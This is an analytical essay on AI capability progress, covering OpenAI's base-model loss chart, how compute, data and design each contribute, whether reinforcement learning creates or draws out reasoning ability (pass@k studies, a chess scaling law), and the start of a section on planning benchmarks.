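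Many journalists took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was ending. *New Scientist* wrote that on many benchmarks, GPT-5 had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When asked for examples for Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the *New Scientist* reporter named the MMLU exam questions and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On HumanEval, GPT-3 had solved none, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. The second gain looks smaller because GPT-5 could add at most 33 points. GPT-4 failed on a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed on a fifth as many as GPT-4.

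Harder tests had more room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects, GPT-4 Turbo (late 2023) solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 9.3% and GPT-5 Pro scored nearly 97% without tools. Obsolete also attributes the disappointment with GPT-5 to timing. GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, whereas people compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old.

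If Epoch is right about the compute, GPT-5 is strong evidence that more pretraining was not the main source of progress in 2025. This is not evidence that pretraining had stopped working, because OpenAI had chosen a cheaper way to improve its product, and nobody outside the company saw what a 10²⁷ FLOP run with the same reasoning training would have achieved.

xAI came closer to trying that with Grok 4. The company pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, Transformer reports, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the better training methods its rivals had developed. Andrew Lohn of CSET said that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Extra compute may well have helped Grok 4 relative to what xAI would otherwise have produced, but it didn't put the company ahead of competitors who used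 less.

### The losses of OpenAI's base models

Until November 2026, outsiders had to infer the quality of base models from finished products. Pachocki's post then gave a direct measure, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, responded with a figure for his company's MAI-2 Base, which Microsoft had tested on the same code with OpenAI's permission.

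| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4's | about 2.5 | about 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI's model behind the mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

The last column is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the log-perplexity. It is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens, so a few tokens with tiny probabilities lower it sharply. Because these probabilities multiply over a passage, the rise from 40% to 47% made a typical stretch of 100 tokens $e^{15}$ times as probable, or about three million times.

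OpenAI doesn't name the model at 0.76 in its text, but it is probably GPT-6.2 Astra. The chart also includes a newer internal model with a lower loss. Microsoft's figure is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's, which came out between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have very similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Across mostly the same models, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose steeply and METR's time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Large practical gains are therefore possible even when the base model's loss barely changes.

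GPT-4.5 is an exception to the flat stretch, because OpenAI scaled up its pretraining and its loss fell. By thezvi's reading, its base model predicted OpenAI's code about as well as the base model of GPT-5.5, which came more than a year later. Yet OpenAI's customers found GPT-4.5 disappointing, while GPT-5.5 was a flagship with reasoning training. Loss on OpenAI's code therefore mostly fails to reflect the difference between the two products.

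The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, a researcher and author of textbooks on language models, argues that the series shows pretraining never plateaued. He calls pretraining important but boring. In his account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it, so a better base model makes the later stages more productive. He finds it fascinating that a next-token metric still tracks perceived performance in practice so well.

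Both readings fit the chart because they mostly concern different years. OpenAI's base models barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, and then improved quickly in 2026. The flat years aren't evidence against the scaling laws, because OpenAI seems to have scaled pretraining little for its main models in that time. The fall in loss in 2026 shows that the loss was still some way from its floor, but not how much the lower loss improved the finished models.

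### Problems with the measuring stick

OpenAI staff quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* explain that they test models on the company's internal codebase because they know it isn't public. Anything public may end up in the training data, and a change to the training method that only helps a model memorise then looks like an increase in intelligence. The staff joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", a monorepo being a single repository that holds all of a company's code. According to Hindustan Times, the test uses a fixed snapshot of this code, so every model is tested on the same text.

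But code is only one kind of text, and developers have become much more interested in it. Raschka cites choosing how much code to include in the training data as typical of the unglamorous work that improves pretraining. A laboratory that doubled the share of code would probably lower its loss on a codebase even if the model became no better at reading history or medicine. OpenAI acknowledges that predicting code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of its oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what it trained them on. It reports the code figures because it relies on them most today, and it recommends also comparing models on general text.

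If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the code in the snapshot, newer models might also predict it more accurately because they write code in similar ways. This would lower the loss without any gain in understanding. The size of the effect depends on how much of its code OpenAI was writing with models when it took the snapshot.

Google DeepMind researchers object in PYMNTS that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. This applies to code too, since a model can lower its loss by predicting bugs exactly as programmers write them. That is one reason to treat the series as a measure of how well a base model has learned programmers' habits, and to expect the tendency to write correct code to come from RL.

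A change of tokenizer could also affect the flat stretch. OpenAI moved from a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to one with about 200,000 for GPT-4o. thezvi reports a concern that the series may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91.

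Without a correction for the change of tokenizer, a flat line between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could hide some improvement. That error would make thezvi's conclusion about post-training too strong, but only a large error would overturn it. It would explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Suleyman says Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, which makes the figure for MAI-2 Base directly comparable. For laboratories with different tokenizers, he suggests measuring bits per byte on other test material, since few companies will get access to OpenAI's code.

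Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, according to thezvi, who doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small test set makes the losses noisier, but every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually difficult sample would raise all the losses and leave most of the differences between them intact. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from 0.91 to 0.76. A systematic problem, such as models getting more code in training, is more plausible.

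### Time on the horizontal axis

Even if every value is right, the chart can't show the effect of compute, because its horizontal axis is the date. Raschka says he would still love to see the same plot against training operations. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation of its research, but it doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute. It says AI systems had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, summarised the process as "with clever ideas, we can make this number smaller".

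The scaling formula can be used to estimate roughly how much effective compute the improvement represents. OpenAI says it doesn't know the value of the floor, which the formula requires, so the table gives estimates for several values. They use the exponent of 0.178 that follows from the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. The second step goes to 0.69, in the middle of the range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities.

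| Assumed floor | Effective compute to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7× | 3× |
| 0.50 | 13× | 6× |
| 0.60 | 41× | 25× |
| 0.65 | 130× | 290× |

The exponent comes from small models and web text, so it may not apply to OpenAI's code at all. Even so, the calculation shows that the compute needed for the next step depends heavily on the floor. With compute growing fivefold a year across the industry, the step takes about nine months of growth if the floor is 0.40 and about three and a half years if it is 0.65, or less if methods also improve.

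OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears its floor, but expects each small reduction to bring a larger increase in intelligence. Gwern's argument about the last bits would predict the same. This makes the claim harder to test, because losses that level off at 0.72 could mean either that the models are close to the floor and improving faster than ever, or that scaling has run out. Only the models' performance on tasks chosen in advance could show which is true.

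Outsiders can estimate the training compute of both Microsoft's model and GPT-4, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much compute contributed. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained its model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. The model is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it uses 80 billion of them for each token. If every chip sustained about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for this hardware, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly two and a half times GPT-4's compute, though the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

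On Kaplan's curve, this much extra compute would lower GPT-4's loss from 0.91 to about 0.87, but Microsoft's model reached 0.819. More than half of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than compute, such as better training text, a better design or more code. If Microsoft's tokenizer produces longer tokens than GPT-4's did and OpenAI didn't correct for it, the true improvement is even larger. We can't divide the improvement precisely from one model and a rough estimate of its compute, but this evidence suggests that a developer in 2026 could get a much better base model than GPT-4 without using much more compute.

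### How much comes from compute, data and design

In June 2026 Microsoft attributed progress mainly to compute. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote transcript, says "The scaling laws are holding." It describes intelligence as a function of compute, which it expects to grow another thousandfold for frontier models within a few years. But Microsoft also says its own MAI-2 Base needed between 4 and 12 times fewer operations than DeepSeek V4 Pro Base for a given result, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. If the figure is roughly right, the choice between two training methods from about the same time can matter as much as a large increase in spending.

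*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is the most careful public attempt to separate the effects of training recipes from those of data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training schedule) and a public collection of text that represented the state of the art. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The text ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection selected by a classifier trained to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

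They then combined training recipes and text from different years to train small models, using up to 10¹⁹ operations for each. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing them by loss would favor models trained on text similar to the test text. They repeated runs to reduce the noise.

Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient from 2019 to 2025, so a developer with 2025 data could match a model trained on 2019 data with a twelfth of the compute. Better model design made training 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were nearly independent. Adding the separate effects of model design and data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so new designs seldom needed new data to work.

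Together the gains multiply to about 44-fold, or slightly less than a doubling each year. Epoch's estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months would imply a 512-fold gain over the same period. Part of the gap probably exists because the experiments were small. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has aimed to make very large runs possible by keeping training stable, reducing the memory it needs or spreading it efficiently over many chips. These improvements barely show up in tests on small models, which seldom have the problems that the improvements solve.

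The estimate for data may be too high for large models. Small models have little capacity and benefit a great deal from carefully filtered text. Large models can still learn something from mediocre text, and strict filtering would leave so little that they would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Developers also train frontier models on up to a hundred times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes quantity even more important. At the frontier, design may therefore have contributed more than 3.7-fold and filtering less than 12-fold. The finding that data matters more than design is well supported only for small models.

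Compute remains important under either estimate. Fivefold annual growth over six years is about 15,600-fold, far more than the 44-fold gain that Patel and Han measured or the 512-fold gain implied by Epoch's estimate. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 72% of the growth in effective compute with the first figure and 61% with the second. These shares are only a rough guide because they combine results from small experiments with the growth of frontier runs, which now includes RL. People can still draw different conclusions from this history depending on the period they consider. Compute was the largest single contributor over the six years, but from GPT-4 to GPT-5, OpenAI improved its models greatly while increasing pretraining compute by much less than the old trend.

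The split also doesn't show what compute would have achieved alone, because compute needs text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText are enough to train a model of 450 million parameters, which takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Reading the collection five times, which Nesov's sources suggest is nearly as good as having new text, would raise the limit to about 6 × 10²⁰. GPT-4 used about 30,000 times that. A company that only added chips to its 2019 data would have run out of useful training text long before GPT-4, so developers had to collect and clean trillions more tokens before the extra compute could do much good.

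## Reasoning, and what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's base models barely got better at predicting code, while its finished products got far better at mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning (RL) was a large part of the difference, but researchers disagree about what it did. It may have taught the models to reason, or it may have made them use reasoning they had already learned in pretraining more often. If the second account is right, the gains came partly from earlier pretraining, and RL would eventually stop producing them if a developer stopped improving the base model.

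### Learning from right and wrong answers

RL with checkable rewards starts from a group of attempts at one problem. Attempt $i$ gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training program compares it with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then raises the probability of every token in an attempt if $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative, with a limit on the size of the change.

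If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The checker tests only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets full credit, and so does every unnecessary step in a successful attempt. If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of 128 attempts would contain at least one right answer only 12% of the time.

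Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. This is the simplest reason to think that the training brings out abilities the model already has instead of creating new ones. The argument isn't decisive, because the model changes after every round, and after thousands of rounds it may often make attempts that it would almost never have made at the start.

### What a base model can do in 256 attempts

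Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If RL creates new reasoning, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve no matter how many tries it gets.

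Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. RL raises the first rate to 90%, but the model stops using the unusual approach that the second problem needs, so its success rate on that problem falls to zero.

| Attempts allowed ($k$) | Base model, pass@k | After RL, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

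Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover on every benchmark they tried. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained with RL on mathematics, programming or problems with diagrams. The RL-trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the model's success rate on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while its pass@256 steadily fell.

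A model with hundreds of tries might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind the correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models could solve. The base model solved 25 of these problems and wrote at least one valid chain for 24 of them. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. RL also makes a model's answers less varied, but the base model still led at high $k$ when the team raised the trained model's randomness to match the base model's.

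Yue and colleagues also found that a base model assigned quite high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, which suggests that RL had selected from solutions the base model could already produce. However, they checked this on only two problems. The crossover is well supported for the models they tested, though these were small by commercial standards and mostly answered single questions. They left open whether much longer RL would eventually make a model surpass its base model.

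A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who needs one answer and can't tell which of the 256 is right. It is more useful when a program can check the candidates, as Lean does for proofs. Pass@k also has a conceptual problem as evidence about where an ability came from. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so whether an ability was already present in the base model is a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce the right solution, given enough attempts.

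How much RL raises the success rate of each step matters a great deal for long solutions. If a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete all ten about once in ten billion attempts. If RL on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will complete all ten 35% of the time. Because the base model could already produce each step, it is reasonable to say that RL only made existing behaviour more frequent, but also that the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

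### Joining skills together

Several experiments have tested whether RL can combine a model's separate skills into a long solution. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) set out the main positions in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Yue and colleagues hold that RL mostly sharpens the base model's existing preferences, while Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that it combines pretrained skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) report evidence for both views, with sudden leaps on some problems and complete failure on others.

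*Composition-RL* (2026) supports Yuan's position. It trained models on pairs of ordinary problems, joined so that the model needs the answer to the first to work out the second. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on ordinary problems, and one with 30 billion reached 78%, compared with 58%. The models had practised only pairs, so the skill of carrying a result forward had extended to longer chains.

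Results were much worse in *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical generalisation. After RL on separate skills, models often solved more than 69% of the problems testing each skill, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined two skills. RL brought no improvement on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most tests that required a kind of solution the model hadn't practised.

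*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the disagreement. Its problems are chains of small calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), where each calculation uses the result of the one before. The experimenters fine-tuned some models on single calculations alone and others on a mixture that included some two-part chains, then trained both kinds with RL on chains of three to five parts. Models that had seen two-part chains improved substantially. The others didn't improve, although they could do every calculation separately.

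The result conflicts with Yuan's, as *Select and Improve* acknowledges, but it fits how the reward works. A model that never joins two calculations fails every attempt at a chain, so all its rewards are equal and it has nothing to learn from. With a few examples, the model sometimes succeeds, and RL can then make success common. Ordinary pretraining text contains many two-step arguments, so large base models can probably already join steps occasionally in most subjects that people write about. They may not be able to where people don't write the steps down.

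### A thousand worked examples

The strongest sign of how much reasoning ability a base model may already have came from an experiment without RL. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 problems, each with a long worked chain of thought. It then did better on competition mathematics than o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much new mathematics, but they can teach it to work at length, check intermediate results and start again when something goes wrong.

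However, a stronger reasoning model from Google's Gemini series wrote the chains. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can learn to reason this way from very few examples, but someone first had to produce a model that already did. Yue and colleagues tested this kind of distillation on a 7B model, using chains from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, which the RL-trained models had not done.

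A thousand examples also don't transfer everything a model learns in RL. Developers at Microsoft needed on the order of a million of one RL-trained model's reasoning chains to bring a fresh copy of a base model up to its performance. The first thousand may bring out a general habit of careful work, while the rest teach methods for particular kinds of problem. If so, both camps are partly right, but no experiment has yet compared the two amounts on the same model.

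### A scaling law that joins the two stages

Arguments about Qwen or GPT models run into the same difficulty because outsiders don't know what was in the pretraining text. Shen and colleagues avoided this by training their own models on chess, where they controlled all the data and could check every move.

The researchers wrote each chess move as four tokens, for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check. The whole vocabulary has 81 tokens. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess, using up to about 52 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on artificial chains of thought. To make each chain, they sampled possible continuations from a pretrained model, arranged them as a tree of variations, and wrote the tree out before the correct line.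 The models thus learned to consider several continuations, written entirely in chess notation, before choosing a move.

In the RL stage, the models solved puzzles with one best move at each turn. A model got a reward of 1 if it played the entire solution and 0 if it made any mistake. Shen and colleagues ran RL on models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They tested the resulting models on 1,480 separate puzzles in five grades of difficulty.

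Over the range they studied, one formula describes the success rate on a single attempt:

$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute spent on RL. The function $f$ gives the success rate at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and rises as the loss falls. The function $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows roughly in proportion to $\log T$, and only a little with $N$.

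Pretraining therefore helped in two ways, because a model with a lower loss did better after the same amount of RL, and a model trained on more games also improved faster. The rank correlation between loss and performance had a magnitude of 0.93 after a small amount of RL and 0.99 after the largest, where 1 means that one ordering predicts the other perfectly. Loss predicted performance after long RL better than it predicted performance before any RL. This matters for the argument over OpenAI's chart because it suggests that the value of a better base model may not show until a developer has trained it further.

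Shen and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20M model, the best share for RL rose from 5% of total compute at small budgets to 32% at large ones. RL did little for a barely pretrained model, but after enough pretraining, the model learned less from another pretraining game than from another RL puzzle. Part of this shift comes from fixing the model at 20 million parameters, which limits the gains from further pretraining. When they also used the fitted law to choose the best model size for each budget, the RL share rose more gradually, from about 20% for a 50M model to 28% for a 680M one. Pretraining took most of the compute in every case.

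### Moves that were nearly absent

RL raised pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, in all the chess runs, but it raised pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, much less reliably. The smallest model's pass@16 improved sharply at first, while that of larger models stayed almost flat and sometimes dipped. Extra pretraining often improved pass@16 more than using the same compute for RL. This agrees with the findings of Yue and colleagues, in a setting that rules out hidden training data.

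RL's effect on the probabilities of individual moves is more complicated. If RL only sharpened the model's existing distribution, the new probability of a move would be proportional to some power of the old one. With a power of 2, a move at 60% would go from 15 times as probable as a move at 4% to 225 times as probable, and the rarer move would almost never be chosen. Shen and colleagues found that this rule fitted only moderately well. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it also raised correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. In other hard positions, it strengthened a wrong move that was already the most likely, which helps to explain why pass@16 hardly changed.

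The rise of these rare moves is evidence against pure sharpening, as Shen and colleagues say, but it is weaker evidence that RL discovers anything beyond the base model's reach. A model that plays a move 4% of the time will play it at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time, so pass@k would usually count the move as something the model could already do. But if solving a puzzle takes three such moves in a row, the model would find all three only about once in 16,000 attempts. RL that makes each move likely has, for practical purposes, made the puzzle solvable.

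The direction of these results is more useful than the numbers. The largest pretraining runs in the chess experiment used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training Grok 4 took nearly eight million times as many. The chess models were also pretrained only on chess, so every token was relevant to the puzzles, whereas very little of the web is relevant to any one task. Finally, the formula can't hold indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. It describes the early part of a curve that must flatten, and only the 20M runs were long enough for Shen and colleagues to estimate where.

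They checked the pattern on language by pretraining a 1B model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They saved 14 versions during the run, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, then trained each with RL on about 25,000 problems. Versions with more pretraining again improved faster and scored higher after the same RL, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to chess. But all 14 versions come from one run of one model, so anything else that improves during pretraining would predict the results about as well as the loss does. The experiment supports the claim that RL gains depend on the base model, but it doesn't show how a frontier laboratory should split its budget between pretraining and RL.

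### How far reward took one large model

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes RL on a large model in unusual detail. The base model is a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, with no synthetic text or chains of thought from other reasoning models, and tried to remove AI-written pages. That makes it better for studying what RL adds than most open base models, which may have learned some of their reasoning from the output of earlier models.

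After several thousand steps of RL, the finished model solved 97.0% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 52.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software. Microsoft describes the improvement as log-linear, meaning that scores rose by about the same amount each time the amount of training was multiplied by a given factor. RL therefore has diminishing returns, much as pretraining does, but the gains had not stopped.

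Pretraining the base model on 33.6 trillion tokens, with a final phase that emphasised mathematics, science and code, took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a third of GPT-4's compute. That was enough for near-perfect results on competition mathematics once Microsoft had also spent heavily on data and RL. This is good evidence that a lack of pretraining compute was not what held models back in 2023.

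The rising success rate doesn't settle whether RL created the ability. Both sides expect RL to raise the success rate on a single attempt, and the base model had already been trained on a great many worked solutions written by people. RL also didn't produce the whole curve alone. When training collapsed or a better base model became available, the developers fine-tuned the newer model on reasoning chains from the earlier run and then resumed RL, so some of the increase may come from improvements in pretraining.

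Microsoft's methods suggest that the narrowing Yue and colleagues saw is partly due to training technique. Its training program measures how varied the model's output is and loosens or tightens the limits on each update to keep that variety near a target. Microsoft also found that reasoning chains from a range of strong checkpoints were a better basis for further RL than chains from the last checkpoint alone, possibly because the wider selection left the model more to explore.

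### The information in a reward

Toby Ord doubts that RL can take over from pretraining as a source of general ability, because each reward conveys so little information. He gives the calculations in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

Reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits, enough to pick it from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and Ord estimates that context reduces it to about 3 for most of pretraining. In RL, a model may generate 10,000 tokens before it receives a signal of whether its answer was right. That signal carries at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at a long agentic task takes about a million tokens,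 which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than in pretraining.

One bit is also the best case. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the result of an attempt conveys on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds 10% of the time and 0.08 when it succeeds 1% of the time. Microsoft's procedure reflects this, since it discards problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 80% of the time.

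Ord raises the main objections himself. These are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from ordinary text. A checker could also give partial credit, which would convey more than one bit. Some bits are more useful than others, too. Much of what a model learns from a web page concerns the exact wording of casual comments, whereas knowing whether a piece of work succeeded is nearly always useful.

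The MAI-Thinking-1 figures support the last objection. Each update drew on at most 12,000 attempts, so a training run of 5,000 updates would give the model no more than 60 million right-or-wrong verdicts, which would fit in 7.5 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, the pretraining text offered about 11 terabytes, 1.5 million times as much. Yet training on those verdicts turned a model that had never seen a reasoning trace into one that can solve nearly every problem in a hard competition. The number of bits is evidently a poor measure of how much a model's performance can change.

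Ord's figure may be a better measure of how much new content RL can put into a model. A few megabytes are enough to select among methods the model already has, but very little for teaching it a library's worth of content. This favours the view that RL draws out existing ability, though it doesn't rule out RL producing new methods. The rules of Go and the result of a game take few bits to convey. DeepMind's AlphaZero had no human games to imitate, but by using computation to play against itself, it found stronger strategies than programs that started from human games.

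Ord accepts this and expects scarce information to limit the range of abilities that models gain. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at one game but learned almost nothing that helped with another, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that their developers hadn't looked for. Ord predicts fewer such surprises as RL takes over, with progress concentrated on the tasks that laboratories train for. Microsoft's results are mixed. Adding mathematics and science problems to the training of its software agent improved the agent's performance on multi-step tasks, but training on agent tasks did not improve performance on single-answer science problems.

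### Putting what RL finds back into pretraining

Developers can get around this scarcity by having a model find good solutions through RL and write them out, then training the next base model on them as text. The next model can then learn from every token, instead of from a single reward at the end. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent models whose developers moved reasoning examples into earlier stages of training. It also cites a finding by Akter and colleagues (2026) that reasoning examples in pretraining bring benefits that the same examples can't fully provide when added later.

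Huang and colleagues studied how much of such data to use. They built an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations, trained a small transformer on every fact separately, and used only some of the facts in multi-step examples. Training on a mixture of single facts and multi-step examples worked better than training on either alone. As the multi-step examples got longer, the best mixture usually contained more single facts, because each long example uses up training budget but covers only some of what the model must know. So reasoning examples don't replace the broad factual text that pretraining normally supplies.

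If a base model was trained on solutions from an earlier RL-trained model, its success in 256 attempts partly reflects that earlier RL, which makes the dispute harder to settle with pass@k. Pachocki has questioned whether pretraining and RL should count as separate stages. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence* quotes him as saying that reasoning models "don't learn how to think in a vacuum" but build on what a model learned in pretraining.

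### Whether today's base models are already good enough

In a November 2026 post, Pachocki derives a policy from this view. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, developers could limit them by agreeing not to train base models below a certain loss until they can monitor the results. OpenAI lists advances outside pretraining as one weakness of such a measure.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, support the proposal but consider post-training a serious weakness in it. They think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough that post-training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher "relatively efficiently". Such a system could then most likely build still more capable ones despite the limit. They say it is unclear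 how far post-training depends on better base models, and they give no calculation.

The years up to GPT-5.2 are the best support for their view, because hardly anyone in 2023 knew how much more post-training could get out of base models like GPT-4's. Yue and colleagues also found that, with six different RL algorithms, the trained model's success rate on one attempt stayed more than 40 percentage points below the rate the base model could reach when given 256 attempts. Even if RL can only draw out ability the base model already has, it was still far from drawing out all of it.

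Pachocki can point to the mathematical results that followed the fall in loss to 0.76, although many other things had improved by then. The chess law gives his position firmer support, since both the level after RL and the speed of improvement depended on pretraining. But the law doesn't contradict Larsen and colleagues. Under it, a weaker base model needs more RL to match a stronger one, and how much more depends on how quickly its score rises with RL compute. Suppose the stronger model scores ten points higher after equal RL, and the weaker one gains five points from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The weaker one would need 100 times the RL compute to catch up. If it gained 20 points from each tenfold increase, it would need about three times as much.

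AI research is a harder case for both sides than chess or competition mathematics. An experiment may take days, so a developer can't make hundreds of attempts at each problem, and often no program can decide whether a research idea was good. Rewards are therefore scarce, which favours a base model that succeeds early. But much of AI research is writing and testing code, where checks are plentiful. To find out which consideration matters more, a laboratory could keep increasing the RL applied to one base model and publish how its performance on unfamiliar research tasks changes with compute. Giving a better base model the same RL would show how much its lower loss helped.

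## Planning, and whether larger models look further ahead

A model can reason correctly at every step and still choose a bad plan, because an action that looks helpful now may block one it needs later. Researchers test foresight with planning problems. The model gets a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A program checks the plan by carrying out each action in turn.

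### Blocks with familiar and unfamiliar names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) adapted such problems for language models. Its most widely used ones come from Blocksworld, where a hand can hold one coloured block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one problem, a red block stands on a blue one, a yellow block stands on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four actions: lift the yellow block, put it on the table, pick up the orange block and place it on the red one. GPT-4 first moved the red block to the table, which added two unnecessary actions, but its plan was valid and counted as correct.

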